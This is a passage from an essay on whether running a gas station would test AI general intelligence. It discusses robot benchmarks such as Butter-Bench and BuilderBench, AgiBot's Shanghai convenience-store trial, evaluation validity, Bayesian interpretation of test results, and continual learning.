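Tan and Jaiswal also repeat an old adage, usually called Moravec's paradox, that what is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. It is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that computers could play decent checkers but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. The pattern still held in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra could solve research-level mathematics problems by September, but in November a robot in Shanghai tore a steamed bun while picking it up.

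The adage is too simple as a general rule. Adding up a short receipt is easy for both people and computers, and predicting next year's fuel prices is hard for both. But the gap between reasoning and handling objects is real, and people explain it in at least three ways.

Moravec's explanation was that animals evolved to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. The older skills have become automatic, so we don't notice how much work our brains put into them. This explains why picking up a cup feels easy, but it doesn't show that a machine can't learn to do it, since engineers aren't restricted to evolution's methods or pace.

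Another explanation is that robots have too little data to learn from. People have written down a lot of reasoning that models can train on, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard their fingers press on a bun. If this is right, robots should do well on tasks for which somebody has collected enough examples, and badly on tasks that are only slightly different.

A robot's failure may instead come from poor sensing. *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026), a Securities Times report carried by 东方财富网, mentions a convenience store chain that tried to have robots sell goods at night. The robots kept smashing cold glass bottles, which get slippery with condensation in summer. A person who feels a bottle start to slip grips harder, but no amount of training would teach a gripper to do this if it can't detect the slip.

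All three explanations could be partly true. The last is the easiest to test, by having a person operate the robot using only its cameras and motors. If the person succeeds, the sensors were good enough. Sharrock and colleagues ran a similar test with an errand.

### Passing the butter

Butter-Bench comes from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. To test the planner by itself, Sharrock and colleagues chose a robot so simple that it needs no vision-language-action model. It is a small wheeled machine with a camera, a distance sensor and a tray, but no arms. The robot's software steers it around obstacles, and the language model only picks commands, such as driving forward, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on the map, waiting, or sending someone a message on Slack.

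They tested six models on six tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Task | What the robot had to do | Average of the six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find packages left near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Infer | Say which package probably holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the person has left their desk, then ask or keep looking | 0% | 0% | 100% |
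| Wait | Stay until the person has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Whole errand | Collect the butter, deliver it and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37%, GPT-5 with 30%, Gemini ER 1.5 with 27%, Grok 4 with 23% and Llama 4 Maverick with 7%. Three people, who gave the robot the same commands through a web page without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand, averaged 95%. So the camera and wheels were good enough, and most of the models' failures must have come from bad decisions or misread pictures.

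The ranking of the models means little because each made only five attempts per task. Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts (40%), one more than Claude. The gap between the models and the people is much too large to be explained by chance.

The models failed in different ways. In the Infer task, GPT-5 drove a little closer, read a sticker about chilling perishables and chose the right bag. Claude identified the same bag as the likely one and tried to get a better view, but it turned too far in one direction and then the other, reported that it was lost and ended the attempt. Sharrock and colleagues scored this as a failure, though they acknowledged that gathering more information when unsure is usually a good habit.

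On the Plan task, models kept choosing points along a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of the walls. Claude succeeded in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because the robot had drifted around the corner through repeated failed moves. The models failed at spatial reasoning even though a map with a grid was available throughout.

The social tasks went worst. In one run, Grok told a user that the butter had arrived, then left for its charger six seconds later. No model noticed an empty desk in any of the 30 attempts. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that the models miss implicit social cues, but the instructions may have contributed, since the researchers told the robot that everyone was very busy and that it should ask questions only when necessary. The people also did worst at waiting, so that task may not have been entirely clear. The paper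 gives their success rate as 67% in one place and 50% in another.

Four of the models each completed the whole butter delivery in two of five attempts (40%), including Grok, which never passed the separate waiting task. The results on the separate tasks may therefore slightly understate how useful the models were.

Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google trained further for reasoning about robots, scored lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues think this kind of training does little to improve practical intelligence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Google hasn't said which Gemini it started from, and the specialised model's speed suggests a smaller one.

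Outside the scored tasks, a model drove the robot towards a staircase because nobody had told it that it had wheels. After being told, it avoided stairs but couldn't always recognise them. It once approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove off the edge. This supports Tan and Jaiswal's point about planners. Text can supply a missing fact about the robot's body, but nobody could write down every fact in advance.

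When the charging dock broke during development and the battery ran low, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of melodramatic text, including a musical about its failure to dock. The episode resembled the early breakdowns on Vending-Bench, and Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce it in newer models.

There don't seem to be Butter-Bench scores for the models of late 2026. The closest thing to an update is a trial in which Claude programs a robot dog. According to Backlist's summary, *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 working alone in June 2026 was about 20 times faster than the previous year's best human team, which had help from Opus 4.1. The dog still didn't fetch the ball. Writing a robot's software is mostly reasoning in text, so a model can get much better at it while barely improving at fetching.

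### Building with blocks

A planner in an unfamiliar place also has to find things out by trying them. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach describe a test of this, BuilderBench, in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*. A simulated robot arm has to build more than 50 structures out of 4 cm cubes. The model receives the cubes' positions as text and can use a ready-made command that picks up a cube and puts it at given coordinates, so it rarely has to control fine movements. It gets three attempts at each structure and writes itself a summary of what it has learned.

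Agents running on the strong models of March 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved many easy tasks, some with as many as nine cubes, but failed the hard ones. One of these asks for a T shape, with two cubes side by side on top of a single cube. The centre of each upper cube is then 2 cm from the middle of the lower one, directly above its edge, and the slightest nudge tips it off. The solution is to turn the lower cube by 45 degrees, so that its corners stick out to

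$$\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 2.83 \text{ cm}$$

from the middle. That leaves each upper cube with 0.83 cm of support beyond its centre. The task allows this because it specifies only where the centres of the cubes should be.

Claude understood that the tower was unstable, but decided that the two upper cubes would steady each other once both were in place, and kept trying to get the first one to stay. In another task, it had to keep two cubes in mid-air, which the arm can do by gripping both at once. Claude guessed that there might be an invisible platform, although its first attempt had already left cubes on the ground at that spot. In a third task, it blamed its errors on an awkward gripper angle and never checked whether that was the cause.

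Ghugare and colleagues think the common problem is a lack of exploration. The agents took the action they expected to solve the task immediately, and almost never acted just to learn something. That would be a serious weakness at a gas station. A manager who wants to know whether a tank is leaking may have to close the pumps overnight, even though this loses sales and doesn't repair anything.

The finding may not hold for newer models. BuilderBench's agents are about six months older than GPT-6 Astra, which learned ARC Prize's games by trying things out. Astra might still struggle with blocks, which slide and topple in ways that the games' pieces don't, but this could be tested because anyone can enter a model on BuilderBench's public leaderboard. BuilderBench also has no human scores. Ghugare and colleagues say that people would play around until they found the trick. That sounds right for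 the T shape, but some people would surely give up after three attempts at the harder tasks.

### Six robots in a Shanghai convenience store

A gas station shop is much messier than a simulator. The closest physical test so far was in an ordinary convenience store in Shanghai, where AgiBot put six G2 robots to work for 24 hours from 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026. The store stayed open, and AgiBot streamed the whole shift online. Ren Guanghui, the company's vice president for research, said in 人民網日本語版's *エンボディドAIロボットが上海のコンビニで「試験勤務」* (2026) that a store is harder than a factory because it has more kinds of goods, customers who want different things, and work that requires several tools.

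Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) reports the task counts and verdicts below, which are AgiBot's own. The reports of problems come mainly from 新智元 and from 茶饮消息's *第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (2026), a more sceptical commentary published two weeks later.

| Robot's job | Tasks counted | Verdict | Problems that observers described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 | Passed | – |
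| Fetching and packing goods | 369 | Passed | Handed over a cola too roughly |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 | Failed | Waited for instructions when shelves had gaps |
| Making coffee | 147 | Passed | Left orders without an updated status at a busy time |
| Clearing tables | 128 | Failed | Scrubbed wood grain as if it were a coffee stain; left the store; mistook a customer's food for rubbish |
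| Serving hot food | 126 | Passed | Tore buns and dropped corn |

Of the 1,730 tasks, 39% were greetings, which require no manual work, so the total is less impressive than it looks. Another 277 were patrols and restocking, but the count doesn't show how many involved filling shelves rather than just checking them. The robot barista made about six coffees an hour on average. That may only reflect low demand overnight, but a human barista could have made that many with plenty of time left over.

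The customers were also unusual, because AgiBot had invited testers to make things difficult. They rearranged the chewing gum, asked for sugar-free cola from a shelf that also held the ordinary kind, and stood in the aisle. *会吐槽“工作好难”还会调侃回应刁难，被全网围观的便利店“硅基打工人”咋样了？* (紫牛新闻, 2026), by a reporter who watched the stream, describes robots putting each pack of gum back in its place and steering around the person and then a box. These were good tests, but a shopper who wasn't part of the event might have tested the robots in other ways.

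The biggest unknown is how much people helped the robots. According to Securities Times, the rules barred human demonstrations and manual adjustments on site, and nobody was to attend the robots at night. Ren told Gasgoo that AgiBot tracked how often a person took over, but the company announced totals only for tasks and customers. Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026) says the publication couldn't establish from the stream whether each robot worked without interruption or assistance. According to TechSpot, it is also unclear from reports whether the machines stopped for charging or maintenance. Ren described automatic battery changes as a future feature, so a person or some other system presumably kept the robots charged.

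Accounts of the two robots that failed also conflict. The 紫牛新闻 reporter, who watched on the first day, wrote that the restocking robot filled gaps without prompting, but AgiBot itself concluded that it lacked initiative. The reporter also wrote that the robots could tell stains from patterns, but 茶饮消息 reported that the cleaner rubbed at the grain of a table. Perhaps these accounts are all accurate but describe different hours. 新智元 reported that the cleaner threw away the customer's food, while 茶饮消息 reported that it only nearly did. 新智元 seems unlikely to have invented the worse version, since the rest of its article is close to an advertisement for AgiBot.

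Why the cleaner left the store matters more for judging the planner. Gasgoo reports that it drifted off its route, which would be a fault in how the robot tracks its position. 茶饮消息 reports that its bin was full and it went looking for another. If so, the planner chose a sensible goal but didn't account for the fact that a cleaner shouldn't leave the building to pursue it. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right without the planner's logs.

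The restocker was passive, as Claudius and Luna were. AgiBot's technicians had found that the fetching robot also did too little work, and 新智元 reports that they gave it a scheduled patrol to fix this, a remedy that would have helped Luna too.

AgiBot says the robots also learn from their mistakes. Genie Master reviews the day's successes and failures and saves advice for the planner, such as using the wrist camera when something blocks the view. The company also retrains the controller on recordings of mistakes that a robot corrected. The design is sensible, but a single day can't show that it works. To show that, AgiBot would have to publish the robots' success rates for their first and tenth weeks.

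### Familiar work and unfamiliar places

In June 2026, AgiBot's G2 robots spent six days in a factory moving tablet computers in and out of testing machines. The company reported a success rate of 99.99% over 64,828 tasks (AGIBOT, 2026), which would be about six failures. A person had to separate two tablets that had become stacked together, according to 上观新闻's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026).

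These robots had worked on that production line for more than 100 days, during which the factory found and fixed about 60 problems. Li Long, who runs the factory's robot business, said the robots can't yet look at a job once and know how to do it, and that each new setting needs its own training. The scarce-data explanation predicts this need for separate training. The robots also fall short of what Nilsson wanted from an educable system, because engineers did much of the learning.

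At least one company has tried and failed to move robots from the laboratory to a real shop. Hongqi, a large convenience store chain in Sichuan, gave up developing a robot sales system in July 2026 after 16 months. 量子位's *老牌便利店机器人售货折戟* (2026) reports that Hongqi had warned that the robot often made mistakes when gripping goods on crowded shelves, and that changes in the light led it to misjudge what a product was or where it stood.

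Other companies have simplified the shop instead, much as engineers did with unattended gas stations. In January 2026 Galbot opened a 9-square-metre store in Shanghai with a robot as its only employee, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Robot-run store debuts in Shanghai* (2026). When a customer asks for a cola, the robot fetches it from shelves arranged for it. Another Galbot robot, in an ordinary chain store in Beijing, took a minute to hand a customer some corn. That robot costs 699,000 yuan, which 茶饮消息 calculates is 155 times the lowest monthly wage the chain advertised for staff.

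Homes should be harder still, since every kitchen is different and nobody arranges it for a robot. Results from homes are also the hardest to compare. itcanthink's post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that tests of mobile robots take a long time to build and run, so most of the excitement is about arms that handle objects. The post suggests using cheap standard robots and written rules for scattering objects, so that different laboratories could run roughly the same test. Until then, a video of a robot tidying a stranger's bedroom is hard to interpret, because we don't know how many bedrooms it failed in. Wozniak's coffee test would at least be a clear standard if the testers picked the houses.

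### A good driver that couldn't run the shop

Waymo's driverless cars show that a machine can be excellent at physical work without being generally intelligent. The cars have driven millions of miles, and by Waymo's own analysis they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Driving requires fast perception, prediction of what other people will do, and precise control, so this is a far stronger result than anything from the robots in Shanghai. But Waymo developed the system for driving, and it couldn't do other parts of running a gas station, such as ordering milk or answering a complaint.

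On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. If so, the episode would not worsen its crash statistics. A human driver who has never seen that arrangement of cones and police cars still understands that the police want everyone to stop. The cars' sensors and steering were presumably working, so the weakness was in understanding an unusual situation.

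Waymo is therefore a problem for anyone who treats success in the physical world as the mark of general intelligence. Tan and Jaiswal can reply that they asked for a broad range of tasks, learned and performed over a long period, and that driving is only one task. That seems fair, but then their argument depends mostly on breadth, and less on having a body than their title suggests.

### Which program made the mistake

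The operator test from Butter-Bench would help explain much of what went wrong in Shanghai. AgiBot could have a person control each robot for an hour through its cameras and arms, then compare the person's mistakes with the robot's. Someone using the same gripper might well drop the corn too, which would mean the hardware was at fault. If the person dropped nothing, the fault would be in the controller. Neither result would show how well a language model reasons.

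The same person probably wouldn't have scrubbed the wood grain for long or thrown away somebody's lunch. Those mistakes look like failures to interpret a picture, the weakness that Humanity's First Exam found in models without bodies. Leaving the store to look for a bin, if that is what happened, was a failure of planning. So were driving straight at a wall and leaving six seconds after announcing the butter.

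A station owner could avoid the torn buns by keeping human staff. But if the model in charge told a cashier to take the rubbish out and find an empty bin, it would still need to account for who was watching the pumps while the cashier was away.

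## What a pass or a failure can show

We expect someone who runs a gas station well to be able to learn other jobs. The blog post *Performance and Competence* describes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that we can't expect the same of machines. A pass could therefore mislead us about what else a model can learn. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, so a failure could be misleading too. We should work out how much we could learn from either result before putting a model in charge of a station.

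### Whether the job measures general intelligence

A test's construct validity is how well it measures the ability its designers say it measures. A mathematics exam in difficult English has low construct validity if good mathematicians fail it because of the English.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks for problems like this. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used a complete real-world task, about a third compared the models with people, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing scores. Most defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as any definition of general intelligence would be. The review covers papers up to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better.

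Running a gas station is a complete real-world task, which puts it ahead of most benchmarks. But Bean and colleagues also ask whether a test covers all the important parts of an ability and distinguishes that ability from others. Running a gas station involves a good deal of practical management but no science and very little mathematics. It may also fail to distinguish general intelligence from ordinary automation, since card readers and tank gauges already run unattended stations. The test therefore needs a station that such machines can't run alone, with staff, a shop and occasional problems such as 1,178 gallons going missing.

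Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing incidental skills, which a task requires but isn't meant to measure. For example, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, researchers should check that the model can produce the format before they blame its reasoning. Likewise, if a model misses a fuel delivery, the owner should first check whether it could use the supplier's website.

### Competence and performance

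In cognitive science, competence is an underlying ability, and performance is what someone does with it on a particular occasion. A native speaker who mistakenly says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines often neglect this distinction, and explains how psychologists use it with babies and chimpanzees.

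Babies seem to know about gravity. When psychologists show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface. They seem to drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall.

Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. To get around this, researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, his failure makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language.

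A model that can't mop a forecourt is like the babies. A model that ordered eggs a café couldn't use is harder to interpret. If it had lost its records, the mistake would be little evidence about its reasoning, but if it had every relevant fact and still ordered the eggs, the case would be more like Nim's.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers doubt that a model's good result shows real ability but take a bad result as proof that the ability is missing. In one study, people beat models at following grammar through deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback for the task. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

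A model sometimes fails because it doesn't use an ability it has. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, which tested models that are now old, describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 making illegal moves in a sliding-tile puzzle. When the tester first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, the model named a suitable algorithm. Given the same puzzle again, it wrote a program that found the correct 15-move solution. So it could solve the puzzle, at least with a computer to run the program, but it needed a hint. A gas station manager doesn't get such hints, so competence at that job includes knowing when to use an ability.

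The distinction can also be used to excuse any failure. Someone who blames missing memory this month can blame permissions next month and the scaffold after that. Testers can check each explanation by supplying whatever is said to be missing and running the test again, as the researchers did with Nim. They could give the model searchable records, authority to pay suppliers, and staff to do the physical work. If the model then failed in the same way, its defenders would have to name another obstacle or accept that it lacked the ability.

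### When a pass would mean something

Engineers could spend a year fitting a system to one station. They could program in every supplier, write a reminder for every staff rule, and tune its prices using years of local sales data. If the system then made a profit, we would mostly have learned that the engineers understood that station.

A pass would be stronger evidence if the site were new to both the model and its developers, and if the model got only the training a new manager would get. The best evidence would come from moving the same system to other jobs, such as running a motel desk or a school kitchen, and recording how much the engineers had to change each time. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between two researchers, Tsvi and Abram, someone compares fixing models' weaknesses one by one to whack-a-mole, because another weakness always appears. Abram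 replies that developers can keep trying for as long as they like. Repeated fixes may produce a capable system, but if the tenth job needs as many as the first, the system isn't showing much generality.

A model may also pass a test of learning by using what it already knows. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that many such tests use realistic settings whose rules the model may know from its training. Models have certainly read a lot about shops, so the station could have a few house rules that exist nowhere else, such as an unusual loyalty scheme, which the model would have to learn.

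*Surprising LLM reasoning failures* treats failures on simple tasks as strong evidence that models don't generalise, but says that later success on the same published tasks would be no evidence that they do, because developers may have trained on those tasks. Discounting those later successes is reasonable. But if failing a new, secret task counts against a model, passing one has to count in its favour.

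### The billion-dollar company

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a much harder example than running a gas station. He says current AIs are nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If people were like current AIs, he adds, they could do small parts of this work, but some other intelligent being would have to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep the project on track.

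A reader objected that this was an insane standard, because hardly any humans could meet it either. Byrnes answered that he meant it as an obvious example of something AI can't do yet, not as a definition of AGI. He wanted to jolt people who look at very hard exam questions and conclude there is nothing left to test. The reader still thought Byrnes had taken an ability that most people have, working things out for themselves, and required far more of it than most people have.

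The objection is right that the example is a poor test. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. But ordinary people can't help to prove the Riemann hypothesis either. In the debate with Abram, Tsvi thinks that a person who also had all of a model's abilities could do far more than the model can. A person with that much knowledge of law, accounting and software might not build a billion-dollar company, but would surely find a customer in three days. This argument assumes that abilities go together in machines as they do in people, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny.

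A gas station trial avoids most of this dispute because many ordinary people can learn to run a station. Not everyone can, though, so the trial would still need human managers for comparison.

### How far one result should move us

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result should change our minds. The numbers here are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that we think a model is as likely to be generally intelligent as not. Suppose also that a generally intelligent system would fail the gas station test 60% of the time, perhaps for lack of memory or permissions, and that a system without general intelligence would fail 95% of the time. If $G$ means that the system is generally intelligent and $F$ means that it fails, then

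$$P(G \mid F) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.39$$

Suppose 100 of 200 systems are generally intelligent, and 40 of those pass, along with 5 of the others. A pass then raises the probability that a system is generally intelligent from 50% to 89% (40 of 45), while a failure lowers it to 39% (60 of 155). A failure is weaker evidence because most systems in both groups fail.

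Changing the test changes these figures a great deal.

| Test | Generally intelligent systems that fail | Other systems that fail | Probability after a failure | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 60% | 95% | 39% | 89% |
| Engineers have fitted the system to this station | 20% | 30% | 40% | 53% |
| The system has good records, permissions and staff | 20% | 90% | 18% | 89% |
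| Founding a billion-dollar company | 99.9% | 99.999% | 50% | 99% |

A pass by a system built specifically for the test may show little about general intelligence. Giving the model records, permissions and staff makes a failure much more informative, and with these numbers a pass remains just as informative. Failing to build a billion-dollar company shows almost nothing about general intelligence, which was the point Byrnes's critic was making.

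People who disagree before the test will probably still disagree after it. With the original failure rates, someone who was 90% sure that the model was generally intelligent should be 85% sure after it fails, and someone who was 10% sure should be about 7% sure. A pass would bring them closer together, raising the first person to 99% and the second to 47%.

Several trials would help, but ten failures with the same cause shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. If the scaffold deletes old orders, it will delete them at every station. The calculation also treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. Anyone who thinks it comes in degrees would have to choose a threshold first, such as the breadth of an ordinary adult.

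### How little a quiet month proves

Suppose that a model runs a station for 30 days without a serious error, such as letting the tanks run dry. If the chance of such an error is $p$ each day, and the days are independent, the chance of a clean month is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

A manager with a nearly 10% risk of making a serious error on any given day would make one every ten or eleven days on average, but would still get through one month in twenty without any. A month without a serious error is therefore decent evidence that the daily risk is no higher than that, but no owner would be satisfied with a risk that high.

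A year without a serious error would lower the limit to about 0.8% a day, which still allows about three serious errors a year. Showing a risk below 0.1% a day would take around 3,000 days without one. A company could collect those within a month by running a hundred stations at once, but it wouldn't learn whether the model gets worse in its seventh month, when its notes have grown long and some are out of date. The trial needs many stations and a long run at some of them.

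### A fair trial

Comparing one model with one human manager would mix up too many causes. It would be better to change one thing at a time.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Different models in the same scaffold | The model's contribution |
| The same model with basic and with better records | How much memory matters |
| A model and a human manager who both work only through text | Differences in judgement and learning |
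| A human manager working through text and one on site | How much harder the text interface makes the job |
| The same model with human staff and with robots | The robots' contribution |
| A model and a simple program that reorders fuel | How much of the job needs a language model |

The most important addition is the human manager who works only through text. Firestone recommends limiting people the way machines are limited, and describes an experiment with images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that an image classifier confidently labels "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When people had to choose from the classifier's labels, they tended to agree with it. A human manager who could see the station only through messages and gauge readings might also order too many eggs.

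*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* reminds researchers who design such comparisons that people, unlike models, get tired. Three people could therefore share the manager's job in shifts, using only written notes to pass on what happened. This would also put them in a position similar to the model's when its context window fills up. They should get the same training and tools as the model.

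Since every instruction would arrive as text, the staff wouldn't need to know whether a person or a model had sent it. Not knowing would stop them from helping one more than the other, and might discourage the sort of pranks that ruined the office shops. Staff would have to record every mistake they quietly fixed.

Before the trial starts, the organisers should publish their criteria and decide which excuses they will accept. They might require a certain profit compared with the previous year, no illegal sales, and correct responses to staged problems such as a faulty gauge. They might discard a day's results because of an internet outage, but they should count forgetting a staff rule as a failure, because remembering it is part of the job.

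Such a trial would be expensive. If 80% of human managers passed and 60% of the models did, detecting the difference reliably would take about 80 stations in each group. Counting errors or measuring profit would take fewer stations than recording only a pass or fail, and would also show whether a manager was improving.

### Whether learning on the job is part of intelligence

Even a fair trial would leave one kind of failure open to dispute. Suppose the model reasons well every day but is no better at the job in its tenth week than in its first. Defenders of the reasoning engine view could say that it lacks lasting memory, which is a separate faculty from reasoning, while critics could say that a system that doesn't learn from experience isn't generally intelligent.

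Continual learning means improving through experience without losing what you already know. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers keep a model's settings fixed during use, partly because further training can overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It compares a model that relies on its notes to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

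That comparison rather helps the defenders. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient with this kind of amnesia, still scored above average on an IQ test after the operation that caused it. Nobody would have trusted him to run a gas station, but he was still intelligent. Critics can answer that he had learned normally for 27 years before the operation, though a model has also learned a great deal before its release.

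The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that the gap matters in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each one makes a single attempt and leaves, and the next has to play from written notes on what went wrong. Users have to teach a model this way, though no student would ever learn from it. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, and found that whatever a model learned about his taste during a session was lost when the session ended.

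Patel treats learning as separate from intelligence when he says that people are useful mainly because they learn, and not because of "their raw intelligence". He also describes the models' programming as the work of a "baby general intelligence". His essay is therefore a better argument that models make poor employees than that they lack intelligence. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes the sharper argument that either models would soon learn on the job or AGI was not imminent.

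Others count learning as part of intelligence. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a general intelligence has to cope with a changing world. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence. The fraction can't be taken literally, but his view fits the definition of intelligence behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, the ability to learn new things.

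Much of the dispute is about whether notes can replace changes to the model's settings. In a discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it the textbooks to read. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard new questions about the subject, because the ideas build on one another and a model does only a fixed number of processing steps before it writes each token. Since its settings haven't changed, Byrnes argues, it starts from scratch each time it reads the textbook, and it can't follow its own notes either. A person would slowly come to understand the book because studying changes the brain.

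A commenter replied that the model could write itself simpler explanations, which later steps could absorb quickly and build on. Nobody has run the experiment. GPT-6 Astra's success at games with unknown rules shows that a model with frozen settings can learn something new and use it, but a small game has far fewer connected ideas than linear algebra. Running a gas station probably does too. The manager mostly has to learn facts and habits, such as which supplier is late and which cashier can't work Sundays, and notes work well for those.

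Notes help only if the model uses them sensibly. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and longer context windows will take models a long way, but it also reports that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples, which Claude ignored.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested models' progress with 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Agents can keep notes and reuse them. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

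These scores don't show whether the agent was learning. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would complete about 24% of the tasks and pass about 46% of the levels, almost the same as Opus 5's scores. Later levels may be harder, in which case a constant pass rate would be a sign of learning. Researchers could test whether the agent was learning by wiping its notes between levels and measuring how much its score fell.

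Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which learning one thing makes the next easier to learn. But he says continual learning is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal, since a model may reach new mathematical insights even if a mathematician would learn the field more efficiently.

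A system that learned on the job would make the gas station test harder to interpret. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that developers now test the same frozen model they release. An AI manager that kept changing might pass in March and be noticeably better or worse by September. Employers accept that people change too, but they keep reviewing their employees' work.

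The disagreement is easier to test if we separate storing information from learning from it. A scaffold can supply storage, but noticing that the bread has run out three Saturdays in a row, working out why, and ordering more before the fourth takes reasoning. If a model with full records and sensible reminders still runs out of bread on the tenth Saturday, the failure is in the reasoning engine rather than in missing memory.
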